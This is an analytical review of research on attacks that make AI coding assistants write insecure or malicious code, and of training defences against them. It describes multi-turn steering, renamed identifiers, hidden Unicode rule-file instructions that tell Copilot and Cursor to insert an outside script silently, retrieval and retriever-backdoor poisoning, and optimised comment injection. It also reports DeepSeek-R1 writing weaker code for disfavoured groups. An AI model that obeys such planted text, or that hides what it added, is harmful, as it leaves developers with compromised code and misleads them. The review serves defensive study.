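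A bigger problem with the comparison to a direct request is that a REDCODER conversation gives the model up to five chances to write something that CodeGuru flags, while a direct request seems to give it one. If a researcher sent each direct request five times and the attempts were independent, CodeGuru would flag at least one answer on 39% of tasks for CodeLlama and the DeepSeek model, 55% for Qwen and 74% for CodeGemma. These are upper limits, since a model that answers a task securely once will tend to do so again, but they are close to REDCODER's rates and in CodeGemma's case above them. Extra turns alone can't explain the whole increase, because ActorAttack also uses several and achieved little. Still, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase comes from steering and how much from repetition.

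The attacker in REDCODER is also the user, so REDCODER, like DeceptPrompt, is more a tool for stress-testing models than a threat to unsuspecting developers.

### A guardrail that reads the whole conversation

In early trials, Mo and colleagues found that ready-made guardrails such as LlamaGuard often missed these conversations because they were trained mainly on single harmful exchanges. The team therefore retrained another guardrail, ThinkGuard, on conversations from their own attack process. They ran it both on each exchange separately and on the whole conversation so far.

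| Model | No guardrail | Reads one exchange | Reads the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 20.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 61.2% | 61.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.3% | 64.3% | 54.7% |

The guardrail was the same in both settings, so the retraining had almost no effect until the model could also see the earlier messages. This fits the attack's design, in which no single exchange looks dangerous. Even with the full conversation, more than half of the attacks on Qwen succeeded.

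The test also favoured the defender, because the guardrail was trained on the same kind of conversation used to build the attacker. A person or an agent who attacks differently might get past it more often. These rates also don't measure how often the guardrail would interrupt a harmless session. Programmers often ask about system calls and memory errors, and if the guardrail refuses to answer, they get neither secure code nor an explanation of the risk.

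### Names in shared code

A guardrail on the conversation screens messages between the user and the model, but much of what a coding assistant reads comes from neither. Štorek and colleagues examined seven major assistants and found that all of them automatically collect code from the developer's project and add it to the prompt. None let the developer view, limit or log what it had collected. The assistants combine the pieces into one text without indicating to the model who wrote which part.

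In the *XOXO* attack, the attacker is a contributor who has permission to change the shared code and renames parts of it. Once a renaming has passed review, his colleagues' assistants read the new name.

Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot with a small web application. They dropped one word from the name of a setting. When another developer then asked for a feature to search a list of questions, Copilot inserted the user's search text directly into an SQL query, the same flaw as in the customer lookup. With the original name, Copilot had used the web framework's built-in protection. The result was the same across several sessions and when they moved the setting to a different file and imported it. They had found this case in earlier experiments, so it shows that the attack can work in a real product, but not how often it does.

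They reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests suggest that this attack no longer works. They don't describe what GitHub changed, so it is unclear whether the fix covers other names.

The success rates come from a simulation in which the prompt contained three solved exercises from the same benchmark and the attacker could rename things in them. Štorek and colleagues consider the test conservative because the examples were random and mostly irrelevant, whereas a real assistant picks code related to the task. But the prompt also told the model to follow the examples' naming and style, which probably made it more sensitive to a renaming and so raised the success rates. The researchers didn't measure either effect.

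Renaming also makes models fail ordinary programming exercises. With renamings found by the search, GPT-4.1 failed 82% of the tasks it had previously solved on one benchmark and 41% on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 failed 92% and 98%. Some of the resulting programs failed just one test, such as a function that went wrong only on lists with a single element. So the attack seems to make models less reliable in general rather than push them towards insecure code specifically, and a missing security check is one of the errors that can result.

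This also limits the attacker, who can't choose a name by reasoning alone, as he could choose an unsafe function to ask for. He has to rebuild the victim's assistant, model and surrounding code on his own machine, search there for a name that works, and guess which feature a colleague will build next. An insider at a company that has standardised on one assistant could do this, but a stranger would find it much harder.

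### Rule files

Developers write rule files to influence a model, unlike variable names, which influence it by accident. A rule file is stored in the project and lists the conventions the coding agent should follow. The agent reads it in every session. Teams share these files and download them from public collections.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), published in March, describes an attack on these files that Karliner and colleagues at the security company Pillar Security developed. They wrote a rule file that looked like advice on good web pages and contained further instructions, hidden using Unicode characters that a screen doesn't display but a language model can read. GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes didn't display them either. When the researchers asked for a simple web page, the assistant added a script loaded from an outside server. The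 hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it. According to SC Media, Copilot and Cursor, another popular AI code editor, both added the script without mentioning it.

Pillar Security published demonstrations without success rates, and it sells products that protect against such threats. The planted script is also malicious code rather than insecure code. Karliner writes that a hidden rule could equally request weak encryption or switch off input checks, but he demonstrates neither. Such a rule would probably work, though, because the models tested by Munir and colleagues readily followed comments that described insecure operations.

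A rule file is more useful to an attacker than a comment in the code because it affects everything the team generates and usually survives when another group copies the project as the basis for its own.

Cursor told Pillar that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing the suggestions they accept, but on 1 May 2025 it introduced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text.

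The warning exposes hidden rules but doesn't stop the model from following malicious ones. A visible rule that recommends an outdated function for compatibility would trigger no warning, and a busy reviewer might well approve it. The vendors' argument about review is also weaker for insecure code than for an added script, because a missing check is harder for a reviewer to notice than a line that shouldn't be there.

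### Code and documentation from a retriever

Assistants can also use sources outside the project. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a large collection of code or documentation for items that resemble the request and adds the best matches to the prompt. Companies often build these collections from public repositories that anyone can contribute to.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, measured how often an assistant writes vulnerable code when some of the code it retrieves is vulnerable. They collected 12,053 real functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The assistant searched a collection of the repaired versions, to which the attacker added vulnerable ones. In the first experiment, the attacker knew the request and planted the vulnerable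 functions most similar to it. The table gives vulnerability rates for a retriever that compares meanings and passes one example to the model.

| Model | Nothing planted | One planted function | Nine planted functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |

The retriever chose the single planted function for 38% of requests and passed on harmless code for the rest. If the increase in vulnerability rates came entirely from those 38%, the planted function raised the rate among them by 40 to 50 points. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether the planted function is retrieved. An older retriever that matches words chose it for only 5% of requests, and vulnerability rates rose by three to six points.

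The models seem to have mostly copied the code they received. GPT-4o's code scored 0.75 for similarity to the repaired original with the modern retriever, and 0.18 with the older one. They could copy this much because the collection contained a finished version of every function the experiment requested. A developer who asks for something new would get looser matches, and probably fewer copied flaws.

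In another experiment, the attacker didn't know what users would request and had to plant vulnerable versions of common functions. Raising CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code to 36% took about 2,400 of them, equal to a fifth of the collection, and an administrator would almost certainly notice an addition of that size.

A language model judged the security of the code in this study, and a manual check found it right in only 77% to 81% of cases, so small differences are unreliable. For example, when the number of planted functions equalled a fifth of the collection's size, Llama 3's rate rose by ten points, even though only 9% of its requests received a planted function. The jump from none to one is too large for such errors to explain.

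Later attacks try to reduce the amount of planted code or the knowledge the attacker needs. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) plants one function for each programming task the attacker expects someone to request. The attacker starts from a secure function for the task, changes how outside data flows through it so that the data reaches a sensitive operation unchecked, and adds comments claiming that the code is safe. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim's system or know which retriever and model it uses.

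The attackers planted 85 vulnerable functions, covering ten types of weakness in Java and C, which made up 0.7% of the collection. All 85 appeared among the top three results for the matching request. Three models then generated code containing the chosen weakness in 80% to 93% of cases. The rate fell to between 40% and 71% with CodeGuarder, a defence that also retrieves security advice and adds it to the prompt, but the attackers had not adapted their functions to this defence. These rates apply only to the tasks the attackers anticipated, and the planted functions are unlikely to affect other requests.

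An attacker can loosen that restriction by also supplying the retriever, which many developers download from a public hub such as Hugging Face. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, trained a retriever that works normally until a request contains a common word such as "file". It then favours code containing a certain identifier, and the attacker plants vulnerable functions with that identifier. When the planted code equalled 0.05% of the collection, a vulnerable function reached the top five results for 51% of targeted requests. More than 40% of the code that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then wrote was vulnerable.

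That is no higher than the 42% that a single well-matched function produced for GPT-4o with an uncompromised retriever, although the experiments differ. The attacker's advantage is that he only has to guess one word of the request, but he has to get both the retriever and the code into the victim's system.

Planted text can lead a model to write insecure code even if the text itself contains no flaw. In *TPIA*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) hide an instruction in a comment of about 12 tokens, which can reach the model through a retrieval collection or a package that the developer installs. They find the tokens using an open model's gradients, which indicate how changing the text would affect the probability of the code they want. The attacker can choose both the insecure code and where it should appear. The attack's success rate averaged 84.5% across 31 test cases on three open models with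 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Comments optimised on open models also worked on two commercial tools, with success rates of up to 93.3% on CodeGeeX and 90.4% on GitHub Copilot. The abstract gives the rates as over 90%, but the introduction shows that these are maximums. As with INSEC, attackers can prepare their text on a different model from the one they attack.

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) describes an attack through documentation. The attacker plants altered manual pages that recommend a package he controls, whose name resembles that of a popular library. One inserted character sequence raises the page in the search results, and another makes the model more likely to recommend the package. The attack succeeded more than half the time for some popular Python libraries, and it could succeed when planted pages made up only 0.01% of the collection.

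An analyser may find no flaw in the generated program, since the harmful code is in the package. The attack works only if the developer installs an unfamiliar package without checking it. Ye and colleagues assume that he will, because he doesn't know the official name and the missing-package error prompts him to install it. This is plausible for a beginner, and perhaps for an agent that installs packages by itself, but their success rate counts recommendations, not installations.

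### Words that have nothing to do with the task

All of these attackers plant something that relates to the code, even if only a variable's name. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) that a description of the customer could also have an effect. Its researchers gave 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They varied only the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) by adding who the code was for. The addition could name a type of organisation, a place or group, or both. They sent every task five times with each of 121 variants, or 30,250 requests per model.

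CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when the added text mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but it doesn't give the rates.

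The 27.2% figure is less reliable than the number of requests suggests, because each variant produced only 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, one or two of the other 120 variants could be expected to be that far above it by chance. CrowdStrike found the effect for several topics that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which is stronger evidence than the single figure because random variation wouldn't be concentrated in those topics. But readers can't check this pattern without the rates for all the variants. A language model scored the code, and it agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled responses.

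CrowdStrike also asked the model for a complete web application for Uyghurs, using several of the sensitive terms together. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no counts for that site.

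CrowdStrike doesn't believe that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Training DeepSeek-R1 to follow the party line might also have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which might then lead it to write careless code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine whether this happened.

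Two further observations fit the idea without confirming it. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the code in detail in its reasoning, so training has clearly given that name a special status. A smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers showed the same bias, often more strongly, but this could also happen if the association came from the text R1 originally learned from. Testing R1 as it was before any political training would help to separate the two explanations.

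The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies the behaviour as an incident because of the indirect harm that flawed code can cause. The entry relies on an earlier report of CrowdStrike's experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

An increase of eight points is small compared with the roughly 50 points that INSEC achieved, but it occurs without an attacker. A developer in Tibet who truthfully describes his employer would get worse code than a developer elsewhere, and neither would have a reason to suspect it.

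### Telling planted text from ordinary text

Pillar's hidden characters are the easiest to detect, because a program can search for them and legitimate rule files rarely need them. The other attacks contain nothing so easy to search for. Renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change what a program does when it runs, so a scanner that looks for harmful behaviour won't find any. Planted functions do contain real flaws, and a company could run an analyser over its collection before using it, but the analyser would still miss the kinds of flaw that analysers generally miss. Li and colleagues also report that the detection methods they tried, which look for unnatural or unusual code, rarely caught their planted functions.

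Štorek and colleagues propose that assistants record the origin of everything they add to a prompt. A team could then find the file responsible for an incident, which the assistants they examined did not allow. The record wouldn't stop the first attack or make a trusted colleague's commit look suspicious. They also suggest that a model could process text from different sources separately, but they think this requires understanding models' internal workings much better. Training on examples of the attack did not solve the problem, and the success rate stayed above 87% on every model they retrained. That figure must refer to errors in general, since the attack never reached that level for vulnerabilities.

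Deleting suspicious text can also remove information the model needs. The project's names, rules and examples help it write code that fits, and the sentence about a customer in Tibet may be true and relevant. A defender who can't safely remove such text has to make the model less sensitive to it or check the code it writes.

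## Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code

A model with good security alignment would write secure code regardless of what the surrounding names and comments suggest. To train for this, a developer needs pairs of examples that differ only in security, and can find them in the commit histories of open-source projects. A commit records a change to the code, including the versions before and after. When a commit repairs a vulnerability, both versions usually do the same job, but only the later one is secure.

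### The tokens that differ

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example adapted from a real commit. The task is to write a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method.

```python
# before the repair
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)

# after the repair
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

Security guidance recommends at least 2,048 bits, so the first version is insecure, and the two versions differ only in the number of bits. Most repairs are more complicated, but in the data that He and colleagues collected, the average program has 367 tokens and the repair changes about 9% of them.

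Training on every token of the secure version would mostly teach the model to import the library and call `RSA.generate`, which it can already do. Training it to avoid every token of the insecure version would be worse, because the model would learn to avoid the import and the call too. So the researchers compare the two versions and build a mask, a list with a 1 for each token that differs and a 0 for the rest. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, then counts only the tokens marked 1. Without the masks, the share of secure programs fell from 92% to 80% for one model and from 91% to 80% for another.

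### SVEN: a learned prefix on a frozen model

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, had already used such masks in SVEN, a method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A language model computes a hidden state for each token it reads, which is a set of numbers it uses to choose later tokens. SVEN places a short sequence of artificial hidden states, called a prefix, before the prompt. Training can adjust the numbers in these states freely because they don't have to correspond to any words. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters, and training took less than three hours even on the largest model.

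They trained two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for insecure code. Let $c$ be the property of a training program $x$ (secure or insecure), $\neg c$ the opposite property, and $m_t$ the mask value for token $x_t$. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)}{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)+P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\neg c)}$$

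$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_t (1-m_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t},c)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The language-modelling term trains the secure prefix to produce 2048 and the insecure prefix to produce 1024. The contrastive term makes each prefix more likely than the other to produce its own version. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same loss as 0.6 and 0.2. The language-modelling term is needed to make the right token likely in absolute terms.

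The last term penalises any shift the prefix causes in the model's predictions for the unchanged tokens, compared with its predictions without a prefix. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w_{\text{CT}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}+w_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, He and Vechev set $w_{\text{CT}}$ to 4 and $w_{\text{KL}}$ to 1.6. Increasing $w_{\text{CT}}$ led to more broken code, and increasing $w_{\text{KL}}$ weakened the control over security.

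Some repairs only add code. In another example from the SVEN paper, a function puts a user's text into a web page, and the repair wraps the text in a call that neutralises any scripts. The insecure version contains no token that the secure one lacks, so marking only the differences would leave its mask empty. SVEN therefore marks the whole changed line in insecure programs, but only the changed characters in secure ones.

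The training data consists of 803 pairs in Python and C/C++, covering nine CWEs. He and Vechev picked them by hand from three existing collections because many of the supposed repairs in those collections were wrong. One collection, built by searching commit messages for keywords, listed a commit as a security repair although it only changed a directory name. When they trained on all 15,207 pairs from the same commits without checking them, the prefixes controlled security less well and the generated code worked less often.

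They measured security on 18 short completion tasks, using CodeQL. The security rate is the share of programs that CodeQL judged secure, after they removed duplicates and programs that would not compile. They measured function separately, on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The results for the model with 2.7 billion parameters, CodeGen-2.7B, were:

| | Security rate | pass@1 on HumanEval |
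|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| Secure prefix | 92.3% | 11.7% |
| Insecure prefix | 36.8% | 12.5% |

He and Vechev describe the loss of function as slight, and it is when the model gets 100 attempts at each exercise (it solves 41.6% without a prefix and 41.0% with the secure one). But a developer who takes the first answer gets about one-sixth fewer working programs with the secure prefix. The security rate also doesn't measure how often the model writes secure code, because it counts duplicate programs only once. If the model wrote the same insecure program 24 times and a secure one once, the rate would be 50%. The experiment tested function and security on different tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the secure programs worked.

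An attacker could also build the insecure prefix into an open model and share the result, or use it in a code-completion service they run. Users would probably not notice, because most of the code would still work. Unlike INSEC, this attack requires access to the model itself.

### SafeCoder: training on both versions

SVEN was designed for models that continue unfinished code. SafeCoder, the method that He and colleagues published in 2024, applies to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. It changes the model's weights, and each of its training examples consists of an instruction $i$, a secure program $o^{\text{sec}}$ and a vulnerable program $o^{\text{vul}}$. It has a loss for each program:

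$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}=-\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}}\,\log P(o_t^{\text{sec}}\mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}},i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}=-\sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}}\,\log\big(1-P(o_t^{\text{vul}}\mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}},i)\big)$$

The likelihood loss $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}$ falls as the repaired tokens become more probable, and the unlikelihood loss $\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}$ falls as the vulnerable tokens become less probable. Suppose a model gives the repaired token 2048 a probability of 0.2 and the vulnerable token 1024 a probability of 0.7. The losses are then 1.61 and 1.20. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses drop to 0.11 and 0.05. The unlikelihood loss rises steeply as the probability of a vulnerable token approaches 1, so it most heavily penalises the insecure choices the model is most confident about. Leaving this loss out lowered the security rate by 5 points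 on StarCoder-1B and 12 on Phi-2.

To protect the model's other abilities, He and colleagues mix the security examples with a general training set that is 5 or 12 times as large. Code models train on 33,000 programming examples, and general-purpose models train on 18,000 samples of conversation. At each step, the training program draws a random example from the combined set and uses $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}$ if it is a security pair and the ordinary loss otherwise.

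They tested six models on 60 security tasks:

| Model | Security rate, general data only | Security rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, general data only | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
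| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

He and colleagues call this security for free, and the loss of working code was small. Pass@1 fell on all six models, but by at most 2.7 points, and a second set of programming exercises showed no consistent loss. SVEN did worse when they adapted it to instruction-tuned models and trained it on the same data. At every weight they tried for its drift penalty, it gained security but lost working code, or the reverse.

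The tests were favourable to SafeCoder, though. They included at least one task for every combination of CWE and language in the newly collected data, and several tasks required an RSA key. CodeQL also checked both the new training pairs and the answers, so a model that learned to pass CodeQL's checks would score well even where CodeQL is wrong.

### What commits can't supply

SafeCoder's researchers replaced most of SVEN's manual checking with an automatic search, which shows how rare usable repairs are:

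1. They started with over 145 million commits from public projects on GitHub.
2. They kept commits whose messages contained security keywords and which changed no more than 40 lines and two files. This left 150,000.
3. They ran CodeQL on the project before and after each commit. It could analyse only 25,000 of them, mostly because the others needed libraries that were missing.
4. They kept the 1,211 cases in which CodeQL found a flaw before the commit and none after it.
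5. They removed errors and thinned out the most common types, which left 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs and six languages.

GPT-4 then wrote an instruction for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security. Every million commits yielded about three pairs. With SVEN's 803 pairs included, the final set contained 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWEs. Training on SVEN's pairs alone gave a security rate 18 to 22 points lower than training on the full set.

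SQL injection, scripts injected into web pages, and unsafe loading of stored objects make up 45% of the 465 pairs. Five of the 23 CWEs have three pairs or fewer, and one of those has only one. To compensate, He and colleagues copied the rare examples until each combination of CWE and language had at least 20 or 40. This raised the security rate in their tests, but copies don't show the model any new code.

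The set has no pairs for server-side request forgery or missing permission checks, which are among the most difficult weaknesses. It has ten for exposure of sensitive information, all in JavaScript, but the only test for that category concerns a web link that opens in a new tab. The 2026 agents that Wu and colleagues tested did worst on request forgery and on keeping data out of responses, so these pairs do little to help with the weaknesses that current models handle worst.

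Training on one weakness also does little to prevent others. On 15 tasks whose CWEs were not in the training data, SafeCoder raised Mistral's security rate from 57.7% to 67.4%, but lowered StarCoder-1B's from 61.4% to 57.4% and hardly changed the rates of the other two models tested. SVEN seemed to generalise better. Its secure prefix raised the rate from 53.4% to 77.1% on four CWEs it hadn't been trained on, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 others.

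SVEN's better result is probably due in part to how the catalogue divides weaknesses. One of the four CWEs, CWE-119, covers memory errors in general. Its tasks include reading an array at a position the user chooses, which is almost the same as a task for CWE-125, one of the nine that SVEN trained on. A model that has learned to check array positions will pass both, so a task from a new CWE doesn't always require a new skill.

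Each example in the pairs is also a single function, but whether a function is secure often depends on code elsewhere in the program. In SVEN's web-page example, the text is dangerous only if it comes from someone the site shouldn't trust, and the function doesn't show where it comes from. A model can learn from such pairs to neutralise text routinely, which is useful, but not to work out when a check is necessary.

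The limit of 40 lines and two files adds to this problem. It excludes commits that mix a repair with unrelated edits, but it also excludes long repairs, like most of those in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

### Generated pairs

Researchers can also generate the data instead of searching for it. In *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) create synthetic training data with guidance from an oracle, the software-testing term for something that decides whether an output is correct. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) uses SafeCoder's two losses to train on 856 synthetic pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, nearly twice as many as SafeCoder's search found. It also mixes in ordinary programming examples, because training on secure code alone can make a model's programs less likely to work.

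Generated data can fill gaps in coverage, since the researcher chooses the weakness and the language. However, each pair must be checked to confirm that the flaw is real and the repair works, so pairs are easiest to generate for flaws that analysers already recognise. A missing permission check is hard to generate because analysers have difficulty detecting it.

In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also regard broad, high-quality data as critical. They train on pairs distilled from language models, using localised preference optimisation. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers so that the better one becomes more likely than the worse one, and the localised version compares only the tokens that differ.

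### Task vectors

More data isn't the only way to improve on SVEN. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, went back to its 803 pairs and changed the method. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after it has been trained for some behaviour. Their method, SecVecCoder, uses two:

1. Train one copy of the model to prefer the secure version of each pair, giving weights $W_{\text{sec}}$.
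2. Train another copy to prefer the vulnerable version, giving $W_{\text{vul}}$.
3. Subtract the original weights from each to get $\tau_{\text{sec}}=W_{\text{sec}}-W_{\text{base}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}=W_{\text{vul}}-W_{\text{base}}$.
4. Add the secure vector to the original model and subtract a multiple of the insecure one:

$$W=W_{\text{base}}+\tau_{\text{sec}}-\theta\,\tau_{\text{insec}},\qquad \theta=1.5$$

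The subtraction works only if the two vectors really differ. With ordinary training, both copies mostly learn the code that the two versions share. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, about 96% of the changes in the two copies had the same sign, so subtracting one vector would largely undo the other. Wang and colleagues therefore used localised preference optimisation. It scores a program by the log-probability of its marked tokens, divided by its length, and compares the two scores:

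$$s(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t m_t\log P(o_t\mid o_{<t},i),\qquad \Delta=\beta\,\big[s(o^{\text{sec}})-s(o^{\text{vul}})\big]$$

The main part of the loss for the secure copy is $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It becomes small once the secure version leads by more than the margin $\gamma$. A second, lightly weighted term rewards the model for still predicting the unmarked tokens. The loss for the insecure copy reverses the preference. With this training, only 17% of the changes in the same Qwen model had matching signs. In the two StarCoder2 models the figure stayed near half, so the vectors were almost unrelated rather than opposed.

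Wang and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks from CodeGuard+, a benchmark that runs functional tests and a CodeQL check on the same program. They also retrained SVEN and SafeCoder on the same newer models, so the secure-and-functional rates can be compared directly:

| Model | No defence | SVEN | SafeCoder | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
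| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 49.4% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

The average gains are about 4 points for SVEN, 11 for SafeCoder and 17 for task vectors. SVEN and SafeCoder had each reported gains of around 30 points, but in security rate. The gap is partly because the newer models were more secure to begin with, and partly because some code stopped working. On the smaller DeepSeek model, SVEN raised the security rate from 69.4% to 80.9%, but the share of working programs fell from 82.9% to 68.0%, and fewer programs were both secure and functional. Wang and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, though they used the settings that the original researchers recommended.

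The lead of task vectors is also less certain than it looks in the table. The model completed each task 100 times, but at such a low temperature that most completions of a task were probably similar. A change in behaviour on one task can therefore move a rate by up to six points. Wang and colleagues chose $\theta=1.5$ after comparing strengths on the same 17 tasks, which favours their method a little. The best strength varied by model, and too much subtraction made programs fail.

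Still, the subtraction helps. Without it, the secure-and-functional rate was 11 points lower on average, and the larger DeepSeek model did slightly worse than with no defence.

On 12 tasks from four CWEs outside the 803 pairs, task vectors raised the rate on every model, by 2 to 39 points. SafeCoder did better on three of the six models, probably because its training data included three of those CWEs. One of the four is again CWE-119, with its familiar array tasks, so this is also a weak test of generalisation.

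Training a task vector took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 to 17 hours for SafeCoder. SVEN trained faster still, but its prefix slowed code generation by 14% to 24%. Altering the model's weights, as task vectors do, does not slow generation.

### Tests with altered prompts

Of these experiments, only SVEN's tested altered prompts. He and Vechev took one task, removing an email address from a database, and changed the prompt in 16 ways. They reworded comments, added spelling mistakes, switched to another database library, and in one version placed a function with an SQL injection flaw above the task. The original model's security rate varied across these versions, but with the secure prefix it stayed at 100% in every version.

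This is encouraging, especially for the version with insecure code nearby, which resembles a planted example. But SQL injection was SVEN's best-covered weakness, accounting for a quarter of its training pairs, and the prefix had already made the code for this task almost perfectly secure. The prompt changes also came from an earlier study of Copilot, and nobody had searched for wording that would defeat the prefix.

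He and colleagues reported no such test for SafeCoder, and Wang and colleagues varied only the sampling temperature. SafeCoder's training gives little reason to expect resistance to an attack, because its instructions don't mention security or include arguments for the insecure version. The model learns to choose the longer RSA key only after a neutral request, never after a comment containing a request for the shorter one. INSEC's comment of that kind worked on CodeLlama-7B, one of the models that SafeCoder improved, so the combination would have been easy to test.

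Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) later tested SVEN and SafeCoder with reworded prompts in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* and found both considerably weaker. They left out HexaCoder and several other newer methods, which either could not be reproduced from the published materials or were variations on methods already included.

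## Training on the model's own insecure output

Commit histories contain few usable repairs, partly because programmers correct most insecure code before they commit it. These repairs also show people's mistakes, and a language model may make different ones. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, avoid both problems by using mistakes made by the model they want to improve. They give the model tasks that are likely to make it write insecure code, have it repair that code, and train it to prefer the repaired version.

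ProSec is also easier to add to a finished model than SafeCoder because it is an extra stage at the end of training. SafeCoder is part of instruction tuning, so a company that wanted to use it would have to return to that stage and repeat any training that came after.

### How ProSec builds its pairs

1. A general language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lists programming situations in which a given CWE tends to occur in a given language. It then rewrites ordinary coding tasks to fit those situations. The new task has to sound natural, and it must not ask for insecure code or mention the weakness.
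2. The researchers generate 10,000 such tasks per CWE, group similar ones and keep one from the centre of each group. This leaves 2,000 varied tasks and costs about $5 per CWE.
3. The target model answers each task several times, and a static analyser checks the answers.
4. When the analyser flags an answer, the target model receives its own code together with a description of the flaw, and attempts several repairs. The researchers keep the repairs that the analyser no longer flags.

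Step 4 works because a model that writes a flaw when given only the task can often repair that flaw when told what it is. Rewriting the tasks also matters, because only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard training set led to code that the analyser flagged. The rewritten tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code.

Pairing flagged answers with unflagged ones can fail, though it may seem simpler than repairing them. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to list the files in a folder and the weakness is command injection, where an attacker adds a command to the folder's name. An answer that runs a fixed example command passes the analyser because it never handles user input. A repair of the flawed answer has to handle that input, so it shows the model how to do so safely.

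Training on these pairs alone could teach the model to add protections everywhere. For example, if a function that neutralises scripts in web pages appeared only in preferred answers, the model might also call it in a command-line program, where it would garble the printed text. ProSec therefore adds utility pairs, which use the task as it was before the rewriting. In each pair, the model's normal answer is preferred and the repaired code from the security pair is rejected.

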